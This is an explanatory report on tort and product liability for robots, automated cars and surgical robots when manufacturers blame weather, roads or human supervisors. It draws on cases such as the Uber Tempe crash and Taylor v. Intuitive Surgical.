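# Liability for robots, drones and connected devices when the surroundings or a human supervisor are blamed

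## How the law decides who pays when a machine injures someone

Robots, drones, automated cars and internet-connected appliances sometimes injure people. Insurance or public health care may cover part of the cost. For the rest, the injured person usually turns to tort law, which requires people who wrongfully harm others to compensate them. The manufacturer can argue that something else caused the injury, such as rain, a road in poor repair, a hacker, or a human supervisor who looked away. How far that argument succeeds depends on a few legal ideas, most of which were established long before robots existed.

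*Introduction to Tort Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) lists three purposes of tort law: to compensate people for wrongful injury, to deter conduct that may cause harm, and sometimes to punish. The first two matter most here because shifting blame away from a manufacturer can leave an injured person without compensation and remove a reason to build a safer machine.

### Negligence

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. The injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove four things: the defendant owed a duty, such as every driver's duty to take reasonable care not to hit pedestrians; the defendant breached that duty; the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate, which always includes bodily injury; and the breach caused the damage.

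Causation has two parts, factual cause and legal cause. A defendant's carelessness is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened but for that carelessness. Legal cause, which American lawyers call proximate cause, requires a link between breach and injury direct enough to justify liability. Defendants are typically liable for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated, but not for remote ones. A manufacturer that blames a hacker or a freak storm often disputes legal cause. It may concede that its machine was involved but argue that the hack or storm was a superseding cause, a later event so independent or unforeseeable that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

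Courts usually measure care against what a reasonable person would have done. *Sophisticated Robots* (Hubbard, 2014) restates this standard as a comparison of costs. A defendant was negligent if the foreseeable cost of accidents was greater than the cost of the precautions that would have prevented them, and the defendant went ahead without those precautions. Courts assess both costs as of the time of the decision, so they leave out dangers that nobody could have foreseen at that time and safety devices that nobody could have built. The test is less exact than it looks because, as Hubbard concedes, "reasonably foreseen" and "reasonably feasible" are extremely vague terms, and lawyers fight most real cases over them.

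The same standard covers people who run machines. They can be negligent in using, maintaining or supervising a machine, or in failing to keep others away from a dangerous one. An employer generally pays for the negligence of its employees at work, so someone injured by a careless remote pilot will usually sue the pilot's employer too.

### Defective products

Product liability gives the injured person a second way to seek compensation. The Congressional Research Service presents it as a form of strict liability, meaning the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. The plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for the rule is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than one injured customer can.

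Everything then turns on the word "defective". American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans. If the blueprint calls for four bolts and one unit left the factory with three, that unit is defective, however good the factory's quality control.
- A design defect is a fault in the plan, present in every unit made to it. The plaintiff generally has to point to a reasonable alternative design, one that would have prevented more foreseeable harm than it cost. Lost usefulness and any new dangers count among the costs. Hubbard's example is a car without shoulder belts, at a time when belts would have cost less than the injuries they prevented.
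- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger that a significant number of users would not know about.

Only manufacturing defects, such as a missing bolt, lead to fully strict liability. For design and warnings, Hubbard explains, the plaintiff has to prove something very close to negligence by the manufacturer. This matters a good deal for robots, because a robot that fails in the rain may well have been built exactly as designed, and the claim will then be about the design. Sellers further down the chain, such as shops, are still strictly liable once the plaintiff proves the defect, even if they had no say in the design. This is partly so that the injured person can claim compensation from someone solvent. But if the design struck an efficient balance between accidents and precautions, no seller owes anything, and injured people bear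 the cost of the remaining accidents.

However, if a manufacturer can foresee that people will misuse a product or fail to guard against an obvious danger, its design and warnings must allow for that. For example, car doors must stay shut in a collision even if the driver was drunk. This rule limits every argument that the user should have done better, since a person who watches a machine for hours will foreseeably lose attention. The careless user may still bear some of the blame, often as a percentage.

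### The United States and Europe

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so a company that sells robots nationally cannot know in advance which state's rules will govern an accident. Judges built the law case by case, and legislatures have since amended it. Juries decide many of the disputed facts, and since neither side can predict a jury well, most product cases that reach that stage settle. Plaintiffs' lawyers typically work for a share of the award and pay the expert witnesses themselves while the case lasts.

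Europe has no single tort law either. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, found that national systems generally combine a broad rule of liability for fault with strict liability for particular risks. Motor vehicles are a familiar example. German law makes the keeper of a car strictly liable, and legislators deliberately kept that rule when they adapted the road traffic act to automated vehicles. Product liability is the main exception to these national differences. The EU harmonised it through a 1985 directive, which a new directive is now replacing.

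Legal systems also differ in how sure a court must be. Most continental European systems traditionally require near certainty, or at least a high probability. Common-law countries, such as the United States and England, require only a probability above 50%. A plaintiff whose account is 60% likely to be true can therefore win in full in a common-law country and get nothing in a continental one, although several European systems ease the burden when proof is unusually hard.

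### Machines that sense, act and change after sale

A delivery robot behaves differently on different streets because its software turns sensor readings into movement, whereas a toaster does much the same thing in every kitchen. The robot's makers cannot test it on every street. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe a "reality gap": developers persistently struggle to make models trained in simulation behave as intended in the physical world, and accidents become more likely when the real setting differs from the training data. The surroundings therefore contribute to nearly every robot accident, so someone can nearly always blame them.

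Software also changes after the sale, and the company that sends an update may not be the one that built the device. After an accident, an expert may have to establish whether a flaw was in the code from the start or was added later, because that determines whom to sue. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies compares two smoke detectors that stay silent in a fire. Anyone can see the bad wiring in the first, but finding the firmware error in the second requires a careful analysis of the code and how well it suits the hardware.

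*Liability for robots I* (2021) starts from the observation that a human operator only partly controls what a robot does, and it found no general rule of liability for such accidents anywhere. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) adds that semi-autonomous systems shift control away from users and towards producers. According to *UKJT consultation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, a draft statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel on law and technology, treated AI as autonomous technology, meaning that its outputs do not follow predictably from its inputs, its reasoning is opaque, and the user has limited ability to control the result.

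The Expert Group gives the example of an automated car that hits a tree. The collision is undisputed, but its cause could be poor hardware, poor software, a misreading of correct data, incorrect data from outside, a faulty update from the maker or another firm, an update the owner never installed, or several of these together.

### A delivery robot in the rain

An invented accident will help distinguish the parties. A delivery robot is driving along a pavement in heavy rain. A supervisor employed by the delivery company watches the robot's video feed from an office across town and can stop it. The robot hits a pedestrian at a kerb that the city has let crumble. The pedestrian's medical bills, lost wages and other losses come to $100,000. At first nobody knows whether the sensors missed the pedestrian in the rain, whether the broken kerb threw the robot off course, or whether a quicker supervisor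 could have stopped it.

| Party | Usual role | In this accident |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Designs or makes the device or its software | The company that built the robot and chose its sensors |
| Software supplier | Writes or updates code, sometimes as a separate company | The company that sent the robot its latest update |
| Integrator | Installs a robot at a site and fits its fences, sensors and interlocks | None; the role belongs mainly to factories and warehouses |
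| Operator | Runs the device and decides when and where to use it | The delivery company |
| Supervisor | Watches the device and steps in | The employee at the screen |
| Outside party | Controls some part of the surroundings | The city, which neglected the kerb |
| Bystander | Has no part in running the machine | The pedestrian |

The manufacturer can blame the rain and the kerb, or it can blame the employee at the screen. The first is an example of the environment defence, the argument that harm came from conditions or third parties outside the machine. The second is an example of the human-in-the-loop defence, the argument that a person supervising or using the machine should have prevented the harm. Both terms are this report's shorthand, and no court would recognise either as a single doctrine. In a lawsuit, a manufacturer might use either argument to deny that the design was defective,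 to deny that the design caused the injury, or to ask the court to put part of the fault on somebody else.

A manufacturer can also blame the surroundings and whoever was supervising the machine at the same time. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. If the robot's manual excludes heavy rain, the manufacturer will blame both the weather and the delivery company that sent the robot out in it.

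### The case against the two defences, and the reply

The worry about these defences is that when several companies and people share control of a machine, each can blame the others, which splits the responsibility. The injured person then has to work out who did what, often from software and records the defendants hold, which makes proof harder and more expensive. That leads to a smaller award, a cheap settlement or no claim at all. A manufacturer that expects to pay for less of the harm has less reason to prevent it. Any of these effects could be absent even if the others occur, so the sections below test them separately.

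A made-up example illustrates the last two. Suppose the pedestrian's lawyer works for a third of the award and estimates a one in two chance of winning. The case is then worth about $16,700 to the lawyer before expenses. If the engineers who can testify about the robot's sensors and code charge more than that, the lawyer will turn the case down, even if the defect is real. Hubbard, who defends the American system overall, accepts that manufacturers are unlikely to pay for defects that do not cause substantial injuries, because those suits are not worth bringing.

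Suppose a better rain sensor adds $50 to the price of each robot, the manufacturer has sold 1,000 robots, and the sensors would prevent exactly one such accident. The sensors cost $50,000 and save $100,000, so the design without them is defective under the cost test. A manufacturer that expects to pay the whole $100,000 will fit the sensors, but one that expects to pay only $30,000 saves $20,000 by leaving them out.

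The manufacturer may still have a commercial motive to fit the better sensor. If the delivery company has to pay the other $70,000, it has good reason to offer more for a robot that has one. This motive disappears when the remainder falls on someone who had no say in the purchase, such as the pedestrian.

The opposing view is that these defences assign blame correctly. A supervisor who could have stopped the robot but was reading a magazine is at fault, and so is a city that neglected its kerbs. If the manufacturer pays for their failures, they have less reason to prevent them. Hubbard points out that keeping a human in the loop is itself a safety measure, long used with cruise control and aircraft autopilots, and argues that existing law already balances safety against innovation. Perlo and colleagues favour new rules but warn that relying heavily on product liability could deter the development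 of useful machines.

The rival view has recent support in England. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special regime, as the technology-law society SCL reported in *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Taskforce's statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers unintended harm and does not bind the courts. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had earlier taken an intermediate position. It thought that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that some people would recover nothing, or less than they would have after an equivalent accident with conventional technology.

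Much of the disagreement is about who really had control. If Buiten and colleagues are right that control is moving towards producers, then a rule that keeps holding users liable will increasingly affect the people who could have done least to prevent the injury. But their claim is about semi-autonomous systems in general, while a court has to decide how much control one supervisor had, given the particular robot, the screen and the time available to react.

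## Blaming the human supervisor

A manufacturer can blame the supervisor through several legal arguments, each with its own weakness. The simplest is negligence, which holds that the supervisor bears some or all of the fault because a careful person would have been watching and the supervisor was not. If the supervisor is also the injured person, such as a driver hurt in a partly automated car, this argument reduces the driver's award. If a bystander is injured, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Autopilot case covered in the later section on dividing fault, it shifts part of the damages to the supervisor.

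Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, notes that most AI at the time helped people make decisions rather than acting alone, often in fields such as medicine and partly automated driving where negligence law already applied. The hard part is choosing the standard of care. Nearly every supervisor will at some point fall short of what a perfectly alert person would have done, but many will meet a standard based on what ordinary people can manage after two hours in front of a machine that has made no mistakes.

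The supervisor's carelessness must also be a factual cause of the injury. If an alert supervisor would have hit the pedestrian too, the carelessness was not a factual cause, however bad it looks on video.

A manufacturer may also argue that the user ignored a warning or misused the product. It usually wants the court to treat the user's conduct as a superseding cause, which would relieve it of liability rather than just reduce its share of the fault. The injured person usually answers that the misuse was foreseeable. A company that has disciplined supervisors for looking at their phones will struggle to say that it never expected one to do so, and its complaint files and camera footage may be the injured person's best evidence. If the misuse was foreseeable, the manufacturer can still be liable, but the supervisor can also be at fault, and the court may divide the damages between them.

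Finally, the manufacturer may argue that a trained professional stood between it and the victim. This argument comes up mostly in medicine, and the surgical robot cases below show how far courts accept it.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

The best-documented example of failed supervision is a fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, described by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report also reviews decades of research on "automation complacency", the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less closely than they should. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. The agency concluded that "humans are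 very poor at" watching automation for failures.

People are worse at catching failures when failures are rare, so a more reliable machine tends to produce a more complacent supervisor. This complicates the human-in-the-loop defence. When a manufacturer improves its software, total accidents may fall, but the remaining errors can become harder for anyone to catch. A manufacturer that then uses this defence is blaming the supervisor for accidents they have become less able to prevent.

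*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that their skills fade when the machine does the flying. In an emergency, they must then take over at short notice when they are out of practice.

Time is the other constraint. At 100 km/h a car travels about 27.8 metres per second, so it covers about 83 metres in three seconds, before any braking. A three-second response is not unusually slow. Some 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car alerted its safety driver that the automated system was disengaging, and the driver took over three seconds later. One handover by one trained employee can't establish an average, but it gives some sense of how long a routine handover with a clear alert can take. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

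After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of partly automated vehicles to develop better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. A company that received this request could hardly claim that it didn't expect some drivers to be distracted.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber had designed the system and ran the test fleet, so it was both manufacturer and operator. Its employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the supervisor.

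The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the driver:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around | Looking down |
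| 1.2 | Label returns to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors worked, but the software mishandled their readings. Each time it changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber had foreseen this hazard and left safety drivers to handle it. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely.

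The one-second hold was also deliberate. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the wait began. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The car's standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by a British research centre also supported it.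 After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

The evidence against the driver is also strong. While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. During an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Records from the streaming provider show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Investigators ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

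An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond in time to prevent the crash, although the road curved just before the crash site and even a careful driver might not have seen her as early as the radar did. Vasquez had about one second after looking up. Her inattention therefore passes the factual cause test from the previous section, and Uber's decision to turn off Volvo's automatic braking very likely passes it too. Because an injury can have more than one factual cause, proving the driver's fault does not disprove the company's.

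Uber had also made supervision harder. It originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events, but about five months before the crash it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. That person recorded events on a tablet while also watching the road. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors at the test centre rarely reviewed the footage, usually doing so only after someone had reported a possible violation. When they did review it, they found many violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it already knew that drivers used their phones on the job.

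The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, though people often quote the first part of its finding as if it were a verdict. A federal statute also bars its accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

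### What happened to Uber and to the driver

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). Because the family settled, no jury divided the fault between Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg. Uber resumed public testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. It again put two people in each car and added a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds.

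The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, the county attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. Polk also recommended expert analysis of what the driver could have seen, because the collision video probably did not show the scene accurately.

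Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers disputed the claim that she was watching television. They said the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging application on another phone. On that account, her job was part of what distracted her. Vasquez had given the NTSB a different explanation, that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted it. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested either version.

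*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. If the driver's job was to wait for an alert, the answer is plainly no, because 0.2 seconds is too short to react. But Uber told its drivers to watch the road continuously, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It is harder to say whether a person can keep that up for a whole shift. Uber's rules allowed four and a half hours of sustained driving before a compulsory break.

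### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez seemed to be becoming what Elish, an anthropologist, had called a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system. Elish developed the idea from two older accidents, neither of which involved a robot in the usual sense.

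In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that began the sequence and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

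Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At extreme angles the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it started again when a pilot began to correct the error. The crew had more than four minutes, far longer than any car driver gets, but that was not enough time to recover. French investigators listed design, training and crew response among the causes, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

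Elish explains that under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has by definition not malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however little they fly by hand.

The theory needs some care. Elish accepts that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, so whether the public blamed them too much is a matter of judgement. The evidence is mostly news coverage of a few famous disasters, and the article concerns public perceptions of blame, not court rulings. It also includes a counterexample, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not have known, because the screen showed that the machine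 had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. The publicity came nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the software fault. In Tempe, by contrast, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault.

Even so, public blame can affect compensation. Elish suggests that people who believe an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights. The section on dividing fault covers experiments on whether jurors also tend to blame the nearest human.

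In Tempe, the theory fits the criminal case better than the civil one. Vasquez was convicted, while Uber settled with the family. Blaming Vasquez would not have saved Uber much money in a suit by the family, since she was its employee. Shifting blame helps a manufacturer more when the supervisor works for someone else or is a private owner. Newsday mentions one such person, a Tesla driver whom prosecutors charged with vehicular manslaughter in 2022 after a crash on Autopilot killed two people in California. It was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system.

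### Surgeons and their robots

Surgeons usually control surgical robots' instruments from a console. This makes the surgeon an unusually credible person for the manufacturer to blame, because the surgeon has professional training and direct control of the instruments.

The Washington Supreme Court case *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017) involved Fred Taylor, a patient with prostate cancer. His surgeon had long experience of open surgery but had performed only two operations of this type with Intuitive's da Vinci robot, both under supervision. Taylor's operation was the first he performed unsupervised. Experts testified that surgeons need 150 to 250 procedures before they feel confident with the machine.

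Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to choose patients with a body mass index below 30. Taylor's was 39. It also advised against operating on people with earlier lower abdominal surgery, and Taylor had undergone three. It warned that the patient must be tilted steeply head down, but the surgeon did not position Taylor this way because of his weight. The operation tore Taylor's rectal wall. He suffered lasting complications and died about four years later.

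The doctors and the hospital settled before trial, leaving Intuitive as the only defendant. It relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a manufacturer of medical products meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and can decide what to pass on. Intuitive won after the jury found that it had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

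The Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital itself. Warning the surgeon did not satisfy that duty, even though a surgeon may act as a gatekeeper for the patient. The court compared this to aviation, where an airline needs its own copy of the manual even if the pilots have one. It also held that strict liability, not negligence, governed the claim about warnings.

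The ruling took away a complete defence based on the surgeon's status, but Intuitive kept its best argument for the retrial, which was that the surgeon's negligence was a superseding cause. He had disregarded very specific warnings, and the court held that a jury could consider the argument. Washington courts allow it where the manufacturer gave a warning and did not foresee that the user would ignore it.

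One justice dissented, arguing that if Intuitive owed the warning to the hospital, the hospital could complain about not getting it but Taylor's widow could not. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision a significant and unwarranted expansion of the duty. Miller's law firm represents companies, but the objection is not frivolous, because the surgeon already had the relevant advice. A second copy would have helped only if the hospital had used it to stop him from using the robot or to require more practice first.

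*Taylor* was about a surgeon who went ahead despite warnings. *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, which the Third Circuit decided in 2010, concerned a robot that stopped working. Roland Mracek's surgeon was using a da Vinci robot for a prostate operation in 2005 when the robot displayed error messages. Neither the surgical team nor a company representative could fix it, and the surgeon finished with conventional keyhole instruments. Mracek later had erectile dysfunction and severe groin pain.

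Pennsylvania law lets a plaintiff who cannot identify a defect prove one from the malfunction itself, but only with evidence that rules out abnormal use and other reasonable causes. Mracek submitted no expert report. The federal appeals court upheld a pretrial judgment for Intuitive, mainly because nothing in the record linked the robot's failure to his injuries. Intuitive did not have to prove that the surgeon had made a mistake.

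A human in the loop can also protect a manufacturer by making the cause of an injury harder to prove. When a surgeon completes an operation by hand, the injury could have come from the robot, the surgeon, the delay or the ordinary risks of the procedure, and the patient has to separate these possible causes. *A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019) uses Mracek's case to argue that surgical robotics needs a new doctrine. The appeals court that heard Mracek's case has since said, in a 2025 pistol case, that plaintiffs need an expert only where jurors would otherwise have to speculate. But most claims about surgical robots are technical, and *Slatowski v. Sig Sauer, Inc.*, a note on the 2025 ruling by the law firm Marshall Dennehey, says technical theories of harm may still require an expert.

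Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022), in *Dissecting liabilities in adversarial surgical robot failures*, studied injuries from cyberattacks on surgical robots. They found that Danish patients can avoid the dispute over blame by claiming through a public compensation scheme instead of suing. The scheme pays efficiently, but choosing it removes the manufacturer from the case, so it does little to encourage safer robots unless a regulator supplies that incentive.

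### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has no safety driver to blame, but people working remotely may still be involved, and their role greatly affects liability. A remote driver steers the car over a network. A remote assistant answers questions, such as whether the car may go around a parked lorry, while the software continues to steer and brake.

The Tempe timings suggest that a remote employee could do little in a sudden emergency. Uber's software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 metres away. In that time a remote employee would have had to receive the video, understand it and send back a command. It would make little sense to blame that employee for not stopping the car. It would be reasonable, however, to blame an assistant who told a stationary car that it was safe to pull out when the video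 showed that it was not.

The company's choices also affect what counts as careless. It decides how many cars each assistant covers, what the screen shows and how long a car waits for an answer. If ten cars need help from one assistant at once, a slow reply is mostly due to the company's staffing.

A company that builds the car, runs the service and employs the assistants gains little by blaming an assistant when a pedestrian is injured, because it probably has to pay either way. The defence becomes useful when a contractor employs the assistants. The pedestrian might then face two companies, each with only part of the records, arguing over whether the assistant's advice or the car's driving caused the crash. Remote drone pilots raise a similar problem, which the section on drones covers.

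### Laws that require a human in the loop

Legislators often require that a person oversee a risky machine. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These rules are meant to improve safety, but they also ensure that there is a person to blame if something goes wrong.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price examine this habit using research in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering slogan that lists what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something, assume that a person will be good at it, and put one in the loop. But a person working with an algorithm forms a new system with its own failures, including the complacency that the Tempe investigators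 described. Crootof and colleagues add that the law already influences whether people stay in the loop, often in problematic ways.

They propose deciding what the human is for. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time, information and the power to overrule the machine. Someone who is there to reassure the public or to answer for mistakes may need none of these. The danger is that a law meant to put someone in place to correct errors will instead produce someone who can only reassure the public or take the blame. Uber described its safety driver as the main protection in an emergency, but gave the driver no alert when the emergency began.

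*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* finds that British and EU law concentrates on certain arrangements for human oversight that may not achieve their aims. It classifies the ways in which oversight can fail, many of them outside the human's control, and recommends assigning responsibility according to how a particular arrangement works, to avoid "scapegoating" the human. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones had earlier argued that automation law neglects how far people and machines depend on each other.

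Oversight requirements are still worth keeping, because a surgeon may be able to stop a faulty robot. A better rule would let a manufacturer rely on the supervisor in court only after it has shown, by testing real people over real shifts, that a typical supervisor can do the job. Britain has gone further for self-driving cars by giving the person in the driver's seat an immunity, which a later section explains.

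### When the supervisor deserves the blame

Some supervisors are careless. Vasquez knew Uber's phone rule, and breaking it was grounds for dismissal. Taylor's surgeon went against three pieces of advice on his first unsupervised operation. He made that decision before the operation started, so studies of fading attention don't explain it.

Holding human supervisors liable can prevent injuries. A surgeon who expects to pay damages for recklessly choosing a patient has a reason to choose more carefully. The Washington Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to hospitals, noting that liability gives them a financial incentive to make sure their staff are competent. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. Shifting all of it would weaken these incentives.

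Suing the supervisor can also give the injured person another source of compensation. A surgeon or a delivery company usually has insurance, while a small manufacturer may have little or be bankrupt. Taylor settled with his doctors and the hospital years before his dispute with Intuitive reached the state's highest court. If he had been able to sue only the manufacturer, he would have had no settlement money when the jury found for Intuitive. This reason for holding supervisors liable is weaker for an hourly employee at a screen, who has no such insurance and whose employer is already liable.

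Deterrence works best on choices. The threat of a lawsuit can persuade someone to leave a phone at home, but it cannot make them notice a rare failure after three uneventful hours. Deliberate distraction and involuntary lapses in attention are hard to tell apart, even with a camera pointed at the driver. The NTSB called Vasquez's 26.5-second glance a clear example of deliberate distraction, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Both descriptions may be right, because people who are bored by a machine that seems to need no help look for something else to do. A company that gives them the job of supervising it can predict this.

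## Blaming the weather, the road, the worksite or a third party

If there is no careless supervisor to blame, a manufacturer can still blame the surroundings. This environment defence covers three arguments, each of which depends on different facts.

| Argument | What the manufacturer tries to show | What usually answers it |
|---|---|---|
| The accident happened outside the operational design domain | It set a sensible limit and told users about it, and the accident happened beyond that limit | Use beyond the limit was foreseeable, and the machine could have enforced the limit itself |
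| Something else was a superseding cause | A later, independent event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen brought about the injury | The event was the very kind of danger that called for precautions |
| Someone altered the machine or its site | The machine was safe on delivery, and the accident would not have happened without the change | The machine was already defective, or the manufacturer should have expected the change or warned against it |

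A manufacturer can often win with less than the middle column suggests. A claim may fail simply because the injured person has no expert evidence, as happened in *Mracek*.

### Outside the operational design domain

If the delivery company sends its robot out in heavy rain, which the manual rules out, the manufacturer will argue that a product only has to be safe for its foreseeable uses. On this view, a robot designed for fair weather is no more defective for failing in a storm than a family car is for sinking in a lake.

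The argument requires a specific limit on use. A manual that forbids use in "adverse conditions" gives the delivery company little guidance on when to keep the robot off the road, and an advertisement showing the robot in the rain weakens the restriction further. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, prefer specific warnings to broad disclaimers about unpredictability, which give users poor guidance and leave them to accept large risks. The weather must also have contributed to the accident, so the exclusion is irrelevant if the robot would have hit the pedestrian on a dry day.

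Even a clear limit may not be enough if the manufacturer could foresee that customers would ignore it. For example, rain can start halfway through a delivery, and a company with late orders will be tempted to keep going.

The strongest answer is that a machine able to detect unsuitable conditions could be built not to run in them. A toaster cannot detect that someone has put it beside a bath, but a robot covered in sensors can often detect rain, darkness or a blocked camera, and could then stay off, slow down or stop somewhere safe. For such a machine, the exclusion in the manual becomes evidence for the injured person, because it proves that the manufacturer knew of the danger and left customers to deal with it. Robert Sumwalt, then chair of the NTSB, made a similar criticism in 2017 when he said Tesla had let a driver use Autopilot outside the environment Tesla had designed it for, as Mitchell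 recounts in *Liability in robotics* (2018).

But the injured person still has to show that shutting the machine down was feasible and worth the drawbacks. Fog that hides a pedestrian can also confuse the sensor meant to detect fog. A robot that stops halfway across a road creates a new danger, and one that shuts down in every drizzle may be useless. Smart and colleagues accept some of this. If a car has been thoroughly tested only on paved roads, they would allow either a design that keeps it on those roads or, if the risk is small enough, just a warning.

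Juries do not always agree that a company should have fitted the extra technology. In 2026, a federal jury in eastern Washington heard a claim that Daimler Truck should have equipped a 2022 Freightliner Cascadia with automatic braking for pedestrians. The Cascadia had struck a truck driver who was walking across a truck stop. The jury put none of the fault on Daimler, according to Shook (2026), the law firm that defended the company. Shook calls the verdict an important precedent, although a jury verdict does not bind other courts. The claim was also about a missing braking system, which may be harder to justify on cost than a software rule that uses sensors already on the machine.

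### Tesla in glare and fog

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how well Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) detects and responds to visibility too poor for it to handle. The system steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal.

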